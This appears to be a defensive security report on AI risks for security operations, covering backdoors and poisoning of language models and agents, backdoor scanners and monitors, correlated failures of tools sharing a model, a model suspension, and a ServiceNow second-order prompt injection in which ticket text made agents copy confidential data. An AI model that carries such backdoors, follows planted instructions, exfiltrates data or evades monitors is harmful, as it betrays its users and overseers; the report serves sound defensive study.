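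A backdoor is part of the model's weights. The file loads normally and contains no malicious code, so a malware scanner has nothing to detect. The harm occurs later, when an input contains the trigger and the model gives the answer or takes the action the attacker chose.

A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can expose a file that an attacker swapped on a download site, whatever kind of attack it contains. But if a model already had a backdoor when its publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid.

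### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Language models first learn from a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed less practical as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the largest models learned from 260 billion tokens.

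The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

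The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet they worked about equally well. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the documents' smaller share of the text. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training updates that include poisoned text.

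They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

These experiments differ substantially from an attack on a security tool. Gibberish output could stop a triage agent from giving a verdict, but an attacker would usually prefer a believable false verdict, and it isn't known whether causing one takes more poisoned documents. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering.

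The 72 models also did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues say earlier research is inconclusive about whether backdoors survive that training. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

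### Poisoning an agent's training

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning someone else's model on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process at several points. They used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, and WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites. The backdoored agent sent the user's information to the attacker when it encountered a trigger, such as invisible text on a web page.

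In the best-known result, poisoning 2 per cent of the traces can make the attack succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. On both sets of tasks, a small share of poisoned traces made the attack work almost every time. A developer who finds a small amount of poison therefore can't assume its effect was proportionally small.

An attacker can poison the training traces without editing them. Developers often generate traces by having a stronger model do the tasks, so Boisvert and colleagues planted indirect prompt injections in the web pages and tool results that this model read. The model followed the injections, and its mistakes became training examples for the new agent. The attack always worked when 5 per cent of the τ-bench traces were poisoned this way, and it worked about 92 per cent of the time with 2.3 per cent of the WebArena traces poisoned.

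A SOC might repeat this mistake by fine-tuning an agent on its own past investigations. If a hostile log entry misled the old agent, the new one could learn to make the same error. The study didn't test this with logs, but the risk is a good reason to review old investigations before training on them.

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned already backdoored models on only clean traces. After thousands of examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on τ-bench and nearly always on WebArena. But the researchers had planted those backdoors with a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, so the result doesn't show that one planted at 2 per cent would survive. The experiment does realistically represent an attack by a malicious publisher, who controls all the training data and can poison as much of it as they like.

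The agent fine-tuned on data with 50 per cent poisoned traces completed 39 per cent of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the original model. The comparison is a little unfair, because clean fine-tuning would probably have improved the original model too. But a developer who saw the expected improvement would have no reason to suspect the data. None of the agents did security work, and models this small may behave differently from those that large vendors use.

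### A log classifier that passes its test

Suppose a security team downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to label log events as malicious or benign. The team has checked all its own training data, but the publisher of the base model planted a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning. The backdoor makes the model answer "benign" whenever an event contains a certain string of eight letters and digits.

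The team tests the classifier on 10,000 events that it kept out of training. The classifier labels 9,850 correctly, so its accuracy is 98.5 per cent. None of the events contains the trigger string, so the score would be the same whether the backdoor always worked, sometimes worked or didn't exist.

An intruder who knows the string can now put it in a username or a web address. The classifier marks every event that contains it as harmless, so its error rate on the intruder's malicious events is 100 per cent, while the team expects 1.5 per cent.

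A larger test would hardly help. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lower-case letters and digits, so if the team put a different random string in each of its 10,000 events, it would have about a 1 in 280 million chance of including the right one. Even if it did, one extra mistake would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also warns that model backdoors survive standard functional testing.

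A more useful test is to copy events that the classifier correctly labels malicious, change only the attacker-controlled fields, and look for verdicts that switch to "benign". This could expose a backdoor without the exact trigger if other strings also activate it, as other words did in the models examined in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). But Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly didn't respond to strings that resembled the trigger, so the team can't count on a similar string to reveal a backdoor.

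The team could also replace outsiders' text with neutral names, as AIOpsShield does for operations agents. This would remove the string even if no one knew what it was, but it would also hide evidence from the classifier.

A backdoor's trigger can be something that the defender's own systems supply, such as the date. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. The trained agent gave users the same visible answer with or without the trigger. A team that tested such an agent in December 2025, using the current date, would have seen nothing wrong. From New Year's Day, it would have had to check the agent's tool calls to notice the attack.

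### A backdoor that appears after customisation

Some backdoors don't work until the customer adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains that many detection tools give a model unusual inputs and watch for a suspicious response. These tools may miss such a backdoor if the customer runs them before adapting the model.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The victims customise a model by visual prompt learning, which leaves its weights unchanged and instead learns a border of pixels that makes the model perform a new task when added to every image. The backdoor needs both this border and a trigger, which in the main experiments was a small white square in the corner of the image.

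The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the customer makes the border, so the attack alternates between two steps:

1. Learn a border on similar images, as the customer would, while keeping the model fixed.
2. Keep that border fixed and train the model to misclassify bordered images that contain the white square, while still classifying other images correctly.

Two rounds were enough for the square to make a ResNet50 model, customised to recognise animals and vehicles, classify 98.66 per cent of images as the class the attacker had chosen, compared with 12.44 per cent on a clean model. The attack worked even though the customer had learned a separate border on different images. On the uncustomised models, the square had no more effect than on clean ones.

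They then tried six defences, the first four of them on six backdoored models and the last two on one model.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each label | Judged all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates the model's neurons to find compromised ones | Judged all six models clean |
| MNTD | Uses classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | Clearly flagged two models and mostly missed four |
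| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | Left the backdoor working |
| CLP | Removes suspicious parts of the network | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the backdoor | Failed, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the backdoor's two conditions. Those conditions can't fully explain why the first three defences failed, because the researchers ran them on models that already had the learned border.

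A careful customer might also have noticed that the backdoored ResNet50 scored 72 per cent on its original task, whereas the clean version scored 76 per cent. Comparing a download with its published score takes little effort, although a customer may put a small drop down to differences in testing. The rise in accuracy on the new task, from 52 to 91 per cent, might also have discouraged the customer from investigating. Accuracy rose because the attacker had already trained the model on similar images.

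The attack is less practical against a SOC. The attacker needs a good idea of the customer's task, and the customer has to follow the publisher's scheme for matching old labels to new ones. Yang and colleagues tested the attack only on images, and a SOC that uses a language model to read logs would not normally customise it with a border of pixels.

Related attacks exploit fine-tuning, which is more common. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a poisoned model by simulating the customer's fine-tuning in advance. The model stayed close to a clean one and could evade existing detectors until the fine-tuning strengthened its backdoor. A team should therefore scan a model again after fine-tuning it, even if the original download passed.

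In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None of the studies examined a deployed security tool or reports a confirmed backdoor in the foundation model behind one. Their results show what an attacker could do under certain conditions, but not how often, if ever, anyone has done it to a security product.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The most encouraging detection results come from a scanner for open-weight language models that Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), it looks for three signals based on how triggers affect a model's internal behaviour. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the malicious output, and without retraining the model.

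*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of the scanner, which found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The detection rate may not carry over to other backdoors either. The log classifier's backdoor has a fixed output, but that output is "benign", the label the model gives most events anyway, so it could be harder to detect than a strange phrase.

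The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers, and it may miss those that depend on context or those where the attacker has trained the model to ignore near matches. Triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation, which *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites from earlier work, are also hard to search for. The scanner also needs access to the weights, so a customer who rents a hosted model has to rely on the provider to run the scan.

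A search that doesn't find the exact trigger can still give an analyst a starting point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A random string like the one in the log classifier has no related phrases, so this kind of search would probably reveal less about it.

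### Detecting a backdoor in use

A defender may not need to find the trigger if a monitor can recognise when it takes effect. One such monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected this with an AUROC above 99 per cent in controlled tests. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random triggered case higher than a random normal one. It differs from the share of alarms that are correct, which also depends on how rare triggers are and where the team sets the threshold.

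A defender who can recognise a trigger can't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language at a known trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch.

Another monitor compares the meaning of a model's answers with what is normally expected. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms, and calls the method production-ready. That claim goes too far, because the tests covered only one backdoored model. The paper leaves other models and subtler backdoors, such as ones that insert flaws into code, to future work.

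False alarms can make a monitor useless even if it catches every attack. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights on their backdoored models. It detected every triggered case but also flagged 97 per cent of harmless tasks on τ-bench and 100 per cent on WebArena.

The monitor had been calibrated on one kind of task and then used on another, so ordinary work looked abnormal. A SOC could have the same problem whenever it adds new software or changes its log format. It should test the monitor for false alarms on current logs, and again after each such change.

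The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms. On τ-bench, it caught none and flagged 89 per cent of the harmless ones. The larger GPT-5 model caught only 29 per cent on WebArena. The malicious action was an ordinary request to an outside service, so a judge could recognise it only from the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps. Two guardrail models, Llama-Firewall and Granite Guardian, did little to stop the attacks on either set of tasks.

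Removing a backdoor may be possible without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised form of training that improved removal in the models tested. Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is less dependable. A team with good reason to suspect that a model has a backdoor should replace the model, since no available test can confirm that the backdoor is gone.

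### What provenance records can prove

Provenance records describe where a model came from. They may include a signature, a file hash, a list of training datasets and an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's components. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that these records make a model's origins clearer but don't by themselves show that it behaves safely.

An honest developer who collects text from the web could unknowingly include 250 poisoned pages. If the developer lists the web as a source, trains the model, signs it and publishes its hash, every record will be accurate, but the model may still have a backdoor. A dishonest publisher can leave the poisoned dataset off its list of sources. A customer who has only the finished weights can't easily check what went into them.

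The records are still worth keeping. A signature and a hash can rule out a swap on the model's way from the publisher to the customer, provided the customer gets the hash and signing key from a trustworthy source. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a base model, teams can use a record of which models were built from it to identify the ones to withdraw.

This only works if teams update the records each time they change a model. Fine-tuning produces a new file whose hash no longer matches the original's, so a team should record the hash of the base model, the exact data used for fine-tuning and the hash of the result. Customers of hosted models can't do this because they never receive the file. They could ask the vendor to name the base model and version behind each product, which would also show whether two of their tools might have inherited the same backdoor.

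## Several security tools on the same model

A customer who knows that two security tools share a base model still has to work out how much protection the second one adds, which depends on how often both tools miss the same attack. Engineers who install backup pumps in power stations face a similar problem, because one cause may stop both pumps.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Suppose each tool misses an attack with probability p, and a share β (beta) of those misses has a cause that affects both tools. The remaining misses are independent. The probability that both tools miss an attack is then about:

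βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The part before the plus sign covers misses with a common cause, and the part after it covers attacks that each tool happens to miss for its own reasons.

If each tool misses 5 per cent of attacks and β is zero, 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both tools. If β is 0.6, both tools miss 3 per cent of attacks through common causes and 0.04 per cent by coincidence. The total is 3.04 per cent, about twelve times as many. The table shows the result for 10,000 attacks.

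| β | Attacks that both tools miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 162 |
| 0.6 | 304 |
| 1 | 500 |

These values of β are illustrative. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from failure records, but nobody appears to have published an estimate for security tools that share a model.

Even at 0.6, the second tool catches about four in ten of the attacks the first one misses. But a single tool with a miss rate of 2.5 per cent would miss 250 attacks, fewer than the pair, so a buyer might do better with one good tool than two mediocre ones.

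A security team can roughly estimate β by running both tools on the same known attacks. If each tool misses 50 out of 1,000 attacks, and 30 of those 50 are the same for both tools, β is about 0.6.

Two products that share a model can have a β below 1, because they may give the model different instructions and combine its answer with different checks. Nakajima's trials showed how much the wording of a request can matter. A backdoor in the shared weights could be harder to avoid, since it might affect every product that passes the trigger to the model.

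The formula also assumes that the team investigates an alarm from either tool. If the team acts only when both tools raise an alarm, it will miss 696 of the 10,000 attacks when β is 0.6, more than it would miss with one tool alone.

### When the attacker chooses the input

A miss rate of 5 per cent is an average over a set of test attacks. Real attackers can try different versions of an attack until one works, then keep using it. For that version, the chance of a miss may be close to 100 per cent.

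Shared models make this search easier, because an attacker can often rent the model behind a product and test attacks on it without alerting the victim. These tests are imperfect, since the attacker may not know the product's instructions or other checks. But text that fools the rented model has a fair chance of fooling several products built on it.

If each new version were an independent attempt, an attacker would need about 33 attempts on average to get past both tools with β at 0.6, and 400 with β at zero. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer. Using a different model for the second tool therefore makes the search harder, but a patient attacker may still succeed.

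### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying the second tool from a company that uses another model should lower β, but probably by less than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. One dataset, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a larger dataset with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

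Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm the difference was only about 2 percentage points after the researchers allowed for accuracy. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a buyer comparing company names would have had no reason to expect this overlap.

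Agreement on wrong answers is different from β. When a file is malicious, a scanner that must choose between "malicious" and "benign" has only one wrong answer available, so two scanners that both miss the file always give the same wrong answer. The buyer needs to know how often both scanners are wrong.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. In the largest group, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 per cent, which suggests that a company with many tools can't rely on comparing them two at a time to estimate how often they will all fail together.

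Chen also found that models from the same provider's family made only slightly more similar errors than models from different families. In a smaller group of 15 models, the correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares a second answer from the same model with one from a different model when estimating unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the study's measure, 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. The same formula gives about 1.05 independent answers for two from one model and about 1.26 for two from different models, so using a different model helped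 but fell far short of providing an independent second opinion.

Some of this correlation may have nothing to do with the models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Forecasting has a similar problem, because an unexpected event makes most forecasts wrong in the same direction. This probably explains part of the result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

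*From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, found much less overlap. At least one of four models made a major error in 150 passages, and in 132 of those only one did. But the study checked only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so it may have missed errors that several models shared.

Together, these studies make independence a poor assumption, even for models from different companies. None of them tested security tools, so none provides a β for such tools.

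How a team combines the tools' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote could discard a correct warning from a single security tool, but a team that investigates any tool's alarm can still act on it.

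### Attacks that transfer between models

Since 2023, researchers have shown that text designed to defeat one model's safeguards can also work on models from other companies, including some whose weights the researchers couldn't inspect. The success rate varies widely between models.

LogJack showed that planted log text also works much better on some models than on others. A false but ordinary explanation, such as a note about scheduled maintenance, will probably transfer better than a strange string tuned to one model, because it may work on any model that treats the log as accurate.

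### Losing the service

Two tools can also fail together when the model they share stops responding. Unlike a missed attack, this is usually obvious, but it may leave a team without automatic triage on several products at once, and an intruder could exploit the gap.

Security software has already had a large common-cause failure, although it didn't involve a language model. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The file made Falcon read memory outside the permitted range, and because Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to watch other programs, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

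CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting and had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at about the same time. If it had started with a small group, it could have seen the crashes and stopped the release. A model provider could cause a similar problem by changing a model that many security products use, though a triage agent would be more likely to give wrong answers or none than to crash the computers it monitors.

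### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a government order made two models unavailable within hours. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

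Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that concerns about Chinese access to Mythos also contributed. The government had not published the order when Snyk's *When a Government Pulls an AI Model* (2026) appeared two days later, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic. But Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

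Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

The suspension affected security users, since the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. Some US organisations got it back after the government gave approval on 26 June. Others could keep using an older model. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview kept it throughout. Cisco and Dragos, a security consultancy, confirmed they still had access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

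Losing Fable 5 probably mattered less to security teams. Two writers for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that even tiny security questions made the service switch from Fable to Opus. Opus, an older Anthropic model, stayed available during the suspension.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. One expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* predicted huge logistical problems for critical industries. But Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. No public report appears to name a security product that stopped working.

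The models had been available for only three days, so few companies can have depended on them. A suspension now could do more damage. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was running in Claude Security and would soon be in partners' defence tools.

Snyk advises companies that depend on a hosted model to have a fallback. Another model from the same provider would have been enough in June, but it wouldn't help if the provider's whole service failed. The team should also test the fallback against hostile input. Otherwise, an attacker who can make the main model unavailable might leave a weaker one judging the evidence.

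### The monoculture argument

The debate over shared software is much older than language models. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk in itself. When most computers run the same operating system, one flaw exposes most of them, and a worm that infects one machine can easily infect the next. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop. They also argued that Microsoft tied its products together to keep customers, which made the software more complex and harder to secure. A trade association that included Microsoft's rivals published the report, but that doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

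One counterargument is that a single supplier can fix every copy at once. Anthropic did something like this before Fable 5 returned, when it trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. Every Fable user got the classifier and its main drawback, which was that it blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

A large supplier may also defend its product better than many small ones could. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch. A security company that trained its own model to be different might not be able to afford this, and its customers could get a model that is less common but easier to fool.

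Diversity also costs money and creates new problems. A second tool needs another contract, more staff time and often another set of access keys. It gives attackers more software to target, such as the Trivy scanner, which they altered to steal its users' credentials. A second tool can raise more false alarms too. If two tools with independent errors each wrongly flag 100 out of 10,000 harmless events, the team has to check 199 events instead of 100.

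Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture could be a sensible defence if software automatically varied each copy. An operating system can do this by arranging its memory differently on each machine, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Customers of a hosted model can give it different instructions, but they all use the same weights.

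The replies are good reasons to share a well-defended model, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. A supplier can repair a flaw quickly only after someone finds it, and central control also allowed one order to disable Fable 5 everywhere. A company can use the best available model for most of its work and spend a smaller amount on a safeguard that fails for different reasons.

### Choosing a different safeguard

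The easiest change is to use a second model from another family, which can be worthwhile even if that model is less accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72 per cent gets a question right, while a group averaging 81 per cent gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same mistake. This is one chosen example, so a team should compare what each tool it is considering actually misses.

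Adding a second model leaves a major shared weakness if both models read the same evidence. Suppose an intruder guesses a password after many failed logins and plants a false maintenance note in the username field. The note might mislead both models, even if they come from different companies. It wouldn't affect a fixed rule that sends any successful login after 50 failures to an analyst, because the rule only counts events. An intruder who knows the limit can evade the rule by stopping after 49 failures, but the rule keeps working when the model provider is down.

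The rule would still fail if the intruder could stop the server from recording failed logins. A third option is to use evidence from another source, such as a separate network device's record of connections to that server. Someone who controls the server can write false entries in its log but would have to compromise the network device to change its record. The second record only helps if it reaches the team separately. If both records pass through the same log collector, an attacker who controls the collector can change or delete both.

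## An agent that recruits a more powerful agent: the ServiceNow case

Two security tools can fail together even if neither contacts the other. When agents can call one another, an attacker can also trick a less powerful agent into recruiting a more powerful one, which is called a second-order prompt injection. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures business software, reported that he had done this with agents from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle IT requests.

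### A ticket that copied another ticket

The agents ran on Now Assist, a platform that ServiceNow (2026) has since combined with other products under the name ServiceNow Otto. Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of record. He also created a user who could open new tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

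The attack then went as follows:

1. The user opened a ticket and put a message to AI agents in its description. It told any agent reading the ticket to copy in the text of a second, confidential ticket before doing anything else, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do this alone.
2. The administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The first agent could not change tickets, so it enlisted the second, which copied the confidential text across.
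4. The user opened their own ticket and read the text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and used email to send the contents of records out of the system. He gives no success rates, so his tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

Both agents in the attack were ServiceNow's own and worked as designed. The only malicious party was the person who wrote the ticket, though TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as malicious agents recruiting others. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, since it launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents on 19 November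 (AppOmni, 2025).

### The settings that connected the agents

Three default settings let the first agent find the second. The language model behind the agents supported discovery, which lets agents find one another. ServiceNow automatically grouped all agents in the same chat assistant into one team. It also made each agent discoverable when a customer published it. Costello says customers often didn't realise their agents were on the same team.

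When an agent needed help, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable agent, so nobody had to design a workflow connecting the two. An administrator could therefore add a harmless summarising agent and a powerful record-editing agent for separate reasons, without deciding that one should be able to call the other.

By default, the agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, which is normally a sensible precaution. If the low-privileged user had asked an agent for the confidential ticket, the system would have denied the request because that user had no right to read it. But the administrator started the conversation, so the system checked the administrator's permissions and allowed everything. The second agent provided a tool for editing records, and the administrator's permissions allowed the agent to use it on those records.

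The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval. ServiceNow has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it happens. One system setting overrides this mode, so that an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. The override is off by default, but a customer who relies on supervision should check that it is still off.

### ServiceNow's response and later changes

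ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because the risk came from default settings rather than a bug.

ServiceNow's position is reasonable because agents that can delegate are more useful and customers can restrict them. But it is a weaker defence of the automatic grouping, as customers can't weigh a risk they don't know they have taken. Since ServiceNow considers the behaviour intended, customers have to review their own settings to prevent Costello's attack. By contrast, ServiceNow patched a separate flaw in its agents and chatbot software, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), which customers could fix by updating.

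ServiceNow has since added controls that would help. According to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, anyone who sets up an agent must now specify who can discover and use it and whose permissions it runs with. The December 2025 release added another required setting, role masking, which limits the permissions an agent takes from the person using it. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), updated in September, explains that the agent gets only those of the person's roles that are on an approved list. For example, if an administrator can read tickets, edit them and manage users, but a summarising agent's list contains only the reading role, the agent can only read tickets.

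This would have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator if the list left out the role that allows it. It might not have stopped the copied ticket, because an agent that updates records needs permission to do so. ServiceNow describes how the limits apply to a workflow, the agents in it and their tools, but not what happens when one agent recruits another on its team.

Role masking doesn't apply when a customer runs an agent as an "AI user", a separate account with its own roles. ServiceNow suggests this for agents that need more access than the people who use them. Someone with few rights could then try to misuse the agent directly, without waiting for an administrator. Access lists restrict who can start an agent but, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, not what it does once it is running.

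Administrators can choose which chat assistants an agent is discoverable in, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*. It is unclear whether ServiceNow has changed the automatic grouping, so customers should check which agents share a team.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of attack in 1988, long before language models, in *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

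Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. Making it reject the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. His preferred solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so they couldn't make it write to the billing file unless they had access to that file themselves.

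In Costello's test, the agent acted with the administrator's authority, but the harmful task came from the user who wrote the ticket. An agent is easier to confuse than the compiler because a language model receives the administrator's request and the text of the ticket in one stream, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate input.

Hardy's solution could still work if software outside the model enforces it. An agent that categorises a ticket could receive a capability only to read that ticket and set its category. Planted text might still make the agent choose the wrong category, but couldn't make it open a different ticket. The drawback is that the agent couldn't compare the ticket with earlier ones unless someone gave it access to them.

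### A triage agent that can call a response agent

Suppose a SOC's triage agent can read logs and ask a response agent to isolate a machine from the network, but can't change anything itself. An intruder tries to log in and fills the username field with a false note that a certain address is spreading malware and needs isolating. The address belongs to the server that collects the company's logs.

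If the triage agent treats the note as genuine, it asks the response agent to isolate the server. The response agent gets a short request from an agent it normally works with, and may never see the log entry that would show an outsider wrote the note. The SOC then loses its logs, even though the agent that read the hostile text had no privileged tools. A team assessing an agent's privileges should therefore include every action that agent can get another agent to take.

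This example is hypothetical, but government agencies have published a similar one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

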